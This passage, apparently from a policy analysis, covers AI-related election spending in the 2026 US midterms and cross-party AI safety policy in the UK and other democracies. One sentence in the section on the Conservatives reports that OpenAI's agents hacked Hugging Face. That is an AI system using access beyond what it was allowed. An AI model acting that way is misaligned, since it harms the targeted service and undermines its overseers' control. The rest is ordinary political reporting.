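The most expensive fight over AI was in a crowded Democratic primary for a safe House seat in Manhattan. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, co-author of New York's frontier safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025. Its first ad tied him to groups funded by the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* judged this inaccurate. Bores had taken donations from people in effective altruism, which Bankman-Fried had also funded.

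By the June primary, safety groups had spent about $19 million to support Bores, $15 million of it from Public First, and Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against him. Sledge puts the combined total at $21.3 million, probably because he counts only the two main networks and relies on their filings. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote and had $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores, and on election night he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

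Both sides claimed some success after Bores lost. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the industry attacked him. Brad Carson of Public First called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", according to a news story reprinted by Encode AI. Leading the Future removed a politician it had targeted, but his replacement holds similar views.

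The race is weak evidence of whether AI will divide the parties, because no Republican voter took part and the leading candidates broadly agreed on AI. Its main effect on party politics may have been financial. Leading the Future lost its second gift from Brockman because of the reaction to the race, and Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from the group in October. If the network loses its Democrats, it is likely to become more Republican.

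### Results in November

Gage lists the results that matter most for judging the groups.

| Group | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, Democrats it backed | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | All won |
| Public First, Republicans it backed | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida), Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) | Only Ricketts won |
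| Leading the Future, in competitive races | Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina), all Republicans | All lost |
| Tomorrow Together's targets | Senators Jon Husted (Ohio) and Roger Marshall (Kansas), and four House Republicans | All lost |
| Guardrails Alliance's targets | Husted, Flint, Buckhout, Jay Feely (Arizona) and Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat | All lost |

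The two populist groups lost none of their 11 campaigns, which targeted ten people because both groups opposed Husted. Nine of the ten were Republicans. Public First reported that 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future could claim 41 of 48, with two races uncalled, because it spread its money over safe seats. The crypto industry also spends on safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the industry's super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of 18 competitive races.

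One House race in Florida shows how little AI policy mattered compared with party. Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer, who lost to the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. Leading the Future had supported Moskowitz in his primary.

A political network with an arm for each party does not necessarily make politics less partisan. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while an advertisement in Texas called a Republican the industry favoured a "MAGA warrior". The industry's donors were paying to make each party's voters dislike the other party, whatever they thought about AI. An AI safety group with two arms could easily do the same.

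Voters crossed party lines more readily when they voted on data centres directly. By 6 November, 40 of 41 local measures across ten states had gone against the industry, with the exception of one in Harwood, North Dakota. A few days later, as more results came in, Hiscott and Hendrycks put the count at 44 of 45. Cato points out that the measures that passed ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and permits, and that 21 of them were in Ohio. Towns with angry residents are also more likely to hold such a vote, so the results overstate how unpopular data centres are nationally. Still, the questions carried no party labels, and supporters of both parties voted the same way.

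### Why the results prove little about the money

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, according to the CBS figures that Gage cites, so most of the populist groups' targets might have lost anyway. For example, if each of the nine Republican targets had a 90% chance of losing without any AI money, there would be about a 39% chance of all nine losing even with unrelated races. The chance would be higher because the same swing affected them all.

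Public First's network supported candidates of both parties on the same issue, so its record offers a rough check on whether its money or its position on AI decided races. If either had, the Republicans it supported should have done nearly as well as the Democrats, but four of the five Republicans in the table lost. The money may still have helped them a little, or Public First may have chosen weaker Republicans.

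Voters gave other reasons for their choices. In a New York Times/Siena poll that let people name any issue, fewer than 0.5% called AI or data centres the most important one (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). Many more people in the exit poll counted the subject as a major factor, but that is a weaker claim than calling it the most important issue. A better way to isolate the effect of the money would be to check whether the targeted Republicans fell further behind their party's previous results than similar Republicans whom nobody targeted.

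South Carolina is the state where AI is most likely to have affected the result. Trump won it by 18 points in 2024, and the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Graham after calling her "Data Center Darline". But Democrats also won in Texas and Kansas, so it's hard to say how South Carolina would have voted without data centres.

### The risk that Republicans will see an opponent

On one reading of these results, safety advocates are becoming part of the Democratic coalition. The winning candidates they backed were almost all Democrats, and the two groups with perfect records spent mainly against Republicans. Democrats also began to campaign on data centres. None of their election advertisements mentioned data centres from 2020 to 2024, but 659 did in 2026, according to Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), a Hebrew summary of a Politico investigation. A Republican who saw those advertisements would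 have good reason to link AI regulation with Democrats.

In the right-wing outlet The Blaze, *Don’t be fooled by Bernie Sanders — tech won the midterms* (2026) argues that left-wing leaders "simply want to control the technology", and that Democrats did not win by running against it. On this view, a Republican who backs regulation hands power to opponents who will use it for something else. A Townhall article complained more mildly that Hawley's moratorium sacrificed economic growth to win votes. The White House has also treated money for Democrats as disloyalty. When Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation, said it would help both parties, a person familiar with Trump's thinking told NBC News that this was "a slap in the face". The White House would presumably be less forgiving of a safety network that did the same.

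Public First's best defence against the charge of partisanship is that it did spend money supporting Republicans. It also helped Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina survive a primary against a more left-wing Democrat, which a progressive pressure group would not do. But most voters will never know who funded whom, and they are more likely to notice that a Democrat attacked a Republican over AI.

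### The hope that Republicans will distance themselves from the industry

Other conservatives drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican technology consultant, said his party's association with "unconstrained Big Tech and runaway AI" was not helping it, although he thought the Iran war mattered more. Brendan Steinhauser, a veteran Republican strategist, wants the party to keep its distance from Musk, David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to a Financial Times report in the newspaper Al Bayan (2026). Amy Kremer, a pro-Trump activist, said in the same report that Republicans had bet on AI money and ignored their voters.

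These people already wanted the party to break with the industry before the election, and Steinhauser now runs a group that campaigns on AI safety, so their reaction is weaker evidence than a former industry ally's change of mind would be. Swarztrauber, however, made a prediction in October that could have proved wrong. He said that a narrow defeat would let Republicans claim their light approach had worked, while a wave big enough to flip the Senate could push them towards tougher bills, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). The wave came, and Hawley called for a moratorium within days. In Florida, Donalds backed state AI rules despite the industry's $2 million.

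Republicans could accept this advice and still distrust safety groups. Anthropic provides much of Public First's funding, and a politician who avoids AI money might avoid that money too, as Lasher did. Hawley and other populists could then support regulation loudly while refusing the safety movement's help. This might help a safety law, but not the movement's influence over what the law says.

The evidence for a Republican change of course is mostly about data centres, and support for a data-centre moratorium doesn't imply support for testing frontier models. The populist groups seem more likely to polarize frontier safety than joint bills with Hawley, because the groups spend almost entirely against one party, while the bills put a Republican's name on the idea.

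### What the votes of 2027 and 2028 would show

Republican primaries will be a better test than November was, because a national swing towards Democrats can't decide a contest between two Republicans. Kentucky and Mississippi hold primaries for governor in 2027, and congressional primaries follow in 2028. If candidates who support safety rules win contested primaries, as Doug Fiefia did in Utah, even when opponents attack them, other Republicans will have less to fear from supporting such rules. If a challenger beats a Republican incumbent by calling AI regulation a Democratic cause, Republican voters will have begun to see it that way.

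Democrats will hold about 54 Senate seats, so they will need roughly six Republicans to end debate on a bill. Votes on frontier testing or incident reports would better show whether AI safety is still bipartisan than votes on data centres or protecting children, issues that already have Republican support. Hawley will need a new Democratic partner for the AI LEAD Act because Durbin is retiring. It would be a bad sign if Republican co-sponsors of the FRONTIER Act did not sign up again once Democrats controlled the committees.

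The safety groups' own choices will matter too. Public First could keep supporting Republicans despite their losses, or decide that its money is better spent on Democrats. Guardrails Alliance has shown that it will oppose a Democrat, and doing so more often would make it harder to dismiss as an arm of the party. Divisions among Democrats may give it reason to do so. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the pressure to deliver results by 2028 to divide the party, which won with very different kinds of candidates.

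## Cross-party AI safety policy in the United Kingdom and other democracies

In 2023, the United Kingdom's Conservative government hosted the first international summit on AI safety and founded an institute to test frontier models. Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election. British parties have not divided over AI safety as American politicians have, but neither government has passed a law on frontier AI.

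### The institute

In November 2023 the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, brought governments and AI companies to Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak also set up the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. Developers agreed to let it test their models, but no law required them to.

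Labour renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Days earlier, US Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* Labour ministers said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and would not work on bias or free speech. The Trump administration made a similar change to its own institute four months later.

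The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. Its budget is around $80 million a year, roughly eight times the $10 million or so that its American counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The British government's autumn 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). It isn't clear how much of that will go to the institute.

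The institute influences ministers. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, who became Labour prime minister in July, told MPs about a letter from the institute's officials, who believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

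But the institute has no legal power over companies, so a developer can withhold a model even if it has shared earlier ones. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. By October officials again had access to major American models before release (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

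### The promised law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, repeated the promise in weaker terms that July. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no AI bill, according to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026).

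Labour could have passed a frontier AI law without votes from other parties, so the opposition isn't to blame for the lack of one. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, which has no filibuster, and the unelected House of Lords can delay most bills for only about a year.

Relations with the United States are one likely reason Britain didn't legislate on AI safety. In September 2026 it stayed out of a Norwegian and Finnish plan for global AI rules that more than 20 countries supported. Darren Jones, a former Labour minister, said the government wanted to stay in step with Washington partly because the AI Security Institute has special access to American models (Hughes, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). If he is right, the institute's success has made ministers more reluctant to legislate. In *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, Hansen, a left-wing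 critic, blames the Starmer government's pursuit of growth and its technology deal with Trump.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, says he would legislate if voluntary testing stopped working (IBTimes UK, *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*). In the autumn he argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacks the data centres and power to build it and copyright law stands in the way. John Buyers, a technology lawyer, thought this overstated, because a developer who trains a model on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is not the same as a ban on training (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

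### The campaign in Parliament

ControlAI, a campaign group, began approaching members of Parliament in December 2024, asking them to sign a statement that calls superintelligence a national security threat and supports binding rules for the most powerful systems. By 5 May 2026 it reported 125 signatories, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses had signed, but the signatories came from several parties. Those listed in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* include Anneliese Dodds of Labour, John Whittingdale of the Conservatives and Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru. Viscount Camrose, who was AI minister in the Conservative government, signed only after leaving that job.

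In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development and use of superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the authorities. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill would also restrict "precursors", the resources that could help someone build such a system. The bill lacked government support, without which bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

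Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses and several parties. On 14 September the committee called for an AI law and a single regulator. It found that existing law mostly applies to organisations that use AI, not to those that build it, and that regulators can't test a system before release or block it (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*). The report mostly concerns discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. But it also recommends prohibitions covering the development of very powerful systems, with the details to be decided after a public consultation, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The committee therefore combined two kinds of harm that many American advocates want to keep in separate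 bills. The government missed its deadline to reply, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

### What the other parties want

The Conservatives agree that AI is dangerous but disagree among themselves about regulation. In January 2025 their technology spokesman, Alan Mak, wrote in *Labour is squandering Britain's lead on the AI revolution* that regulation should be "a last resort" and described Britain's freedom from the EU's AI Act as a benefit of Brexit. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the party's leader, Kemi Badenoch, called AI "a clear and present danger" and criticised Burnham for closing the technology department, but did not propose a law on frontier AI (LBC's *Badenoch criticises move to close department*). In the Lords, the Conservative Lord Holmes wants AI legislation across the whole economy,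 while Lord Harper, also a Conservative, opposes a single regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The Liberal Democrats have pressed ministers hardest for emergency powers. Lord Clement-Jones proposed letting the government order an emergency shutdown of an AI model. Ministers rejected this, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model at home would not stop its development or misuse abroad, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026).

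Reform UK, a right-wing party that campaigns against immigration and climate targets, talks mainly about national sovereignty. Its fullest statement on AI is an essay by Danny Kruger, an MP who left the Conservatives for Reform in 2025. *The Question the Machine Asks*, by Towler, a former head of press for the party, summarises the essay approvingly. Kruger accepts that Britain will depend on American models and wants the country to become useful enough that America depends on it too. He favours more data centres, powered by gas, nuclear and renewable energy. Towler says little about testing or incident reports, so Reform's view of binding safety rules remains uncertain.

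The Greens want the opposite on data centres. Their leader, Zack Polanski, said the government must "slam the brakes" on building them (LBC, *Government must 'slam the brakes' on new data centres*). His deputy, Rachel Millward, has suggested public ownership of AI (Luck, *AI could be brought into public ownership, Green Party deputy leader suggests*). Neither proposal is a safety rule for frontier models.

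Reform and Green voters may have more in common than their parties do. *UK Compass*, a study of British voters, found that of the arguments it tested for AI regulation, only limiting billionaires' power over technology appealed to both groups. This resembles the American alliance against Big Tech, but voters who agree with a slogan may not support a particular law.

### The British climate consensus

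In October 2008 the House of Commons approved the Climate Change Act by 463 votes to 3. The act required an 80% cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, compared with 1990, and created an independent committee to advise on progress. Labour proposed it, and David Cameron's Conservatives supported it. The Conservatives then led the government for 14 years and kept the act. In 2019 Theresa May's government raised the target to net zero, and the Commons approved the change without a recorded vote.

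In October 2025 Badenoch promised that a Conservative government would repeal the Climate Change Act, which she blamed for high energy costs. May called the plan a catastrophic mistake. By then Reform, which opposes net zero, had overtaken the Conservatives in the polls, and Badenoch was trying to win back its voters.

The consensus was worth having, because it lasted 17 years and shaped British policy for most of that time. But a near-unanimous vote, expert advice and support from two Conservative prime ministers did not make it permanent. Agreement was strongest when the target was far away, and it broke down once the costs were closer and a rival party could win votes by opposing it.

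As in the United States, rules on testing frontier models would add little to household bills, but data centres might add more. Towler argues that data centres conflict with the timetable for cutting emissions, and he praises Reform for choosing the data centres. If AI policy becomes part of the dispute over net zero, British parties could divide over it along existing lines. In an early example from Canada, British Columbia's Greens promised in 2026 to halt new AI data centres until the province had better rules, while the Conservatives had accused the governing New Democrats of "rationing electricity" (The Canadian Press' *BC Greens say public must have a say* (2026)).

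### Other democracies

| Place | Measure | Who supported it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, 2024 | Both main parties, 260–1 | In force since January 2026 under a president from the other party |
| European Union | AI Act, 2024 | Main groups of the centre-right, centre-left, liberals and Greens, 523–46 in the European Parliament | Survived a shift to the right in the 2024 elections, though the EU postponed some duties |
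| Japan | AI promotion act, 2025 | Governing coalition and some opposition members | Survived a change of prime minister |
| Canada | AI and Data Act, proposed 2022 | The Liberal government, with criticism from the opposition | Lapsed in January 2025; the AI safety institute continued |
| Australia | Mandatory "guardrails", proposed 2024 | The Labor government | The same government dropped them in 2025 and set up an institute |

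South Korea is the best evidence that a law binding AI companies can win support from both parties. The National Assembly passed its AI act on 26 December 2024, 12 days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law and a day before impeaching the acting president. The parties were bitterly divided but agreed on the act, which combined duties on developers with industry support that both sides wanted. Companies had little reason to fight it, because the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000) and the government promised not to collect fines for at least the first year.

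The EU's AI Act is much stricter, and the dispute over it did not follow party lines. In late 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy, led by parties from the centre, left and right, opposed binding rules for the most general AI models. France wanted to protect Mistral, its leading AI company. The final act kept binding rules for these models. The EU has since postponed duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring software, but not those on developers of general-purpose models.

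Japan's AI act relies on cooperation and has no penalties for companies. The governing coalition had no majority in the lower house in 2025, so it needed opposition votes. In Canada, politicians from several parties have called for an international ban on superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. As in Britain, getting a statement from members of several parties has been easier than passing a law.

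### Why these countries have not split

Cross-party AI safety policy does not require a multiparty system or proportional voting. Britain and Canada elect their lower houses much as the United States does, with one winner in each district. South Korea fills most of its legislative seats that way too, and two parties dominate. Having more parties may stop one opposition party from making a cause its own, but the growth of Reform UK gave the Conservatives a reason to abandon the climate consensus.

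The United Kingdom has no large AI industry of its own. Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, said that frontier technology "does in the main come from the US and China" (LBC's *UK will 'heed the warnings' about AI risks*). Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google owns it. British law also limits campaign spending, so AI investors can't spend on elections on the scale of an American super PAC. These two facts probably help to explain why the British debate is calmer than the American one. They can't be the whole explanation, because South Korea has large AI companies and still passed its AI act almost unanimously. Having few developers also weakens a government's bargaining position, since companies abroad can withhold their models.

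AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July 2026, according to a Financial Times passage quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. In November he called it "unbelievable" how much the issue had grown since then (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). AI's low salience probably made it easier for Labour to keep an institute set up by the Conservatives in 2024, and also to forget its own manifesto promise. So far, more attention has led the opposition to accuse Burnham of doing too little. But five months is a short test, and Canada's consensus on COVID-19 lasted almost two years before vaccine mandates broke it.

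Burnham acted on a letter from the institute's officials, and Badenoch cited her own security briefings, so both main parties seem to rely on government experts. Trust in experts is unlikely to be enough to keep the parties in agreement, since the Climate Change Act also had an expert committee and they still split over climate policy.

Britain differs most clearly from the United States in what its party leaders say about AI. By the autumn of 2026 Burnham, Badenoch and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, had all described AI as a security danger, while Trump had called the warnings a "hoax". If party cues matter as much as the American research suggests, British voters have had less reason to divide along party lines. But Burnham has not yet asked the other parties to vote for rules that AI companies oppose.

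The next general election is due by August 2029. Because the institute has no statute of its own, a new government could close it or change its mission without a vote in Parliament. A frontier AI law would protect it better, though a Commons majority can repeal almost any British law. Badenoch would need such a majority to repeal the Climate Change Act, which remains in force.
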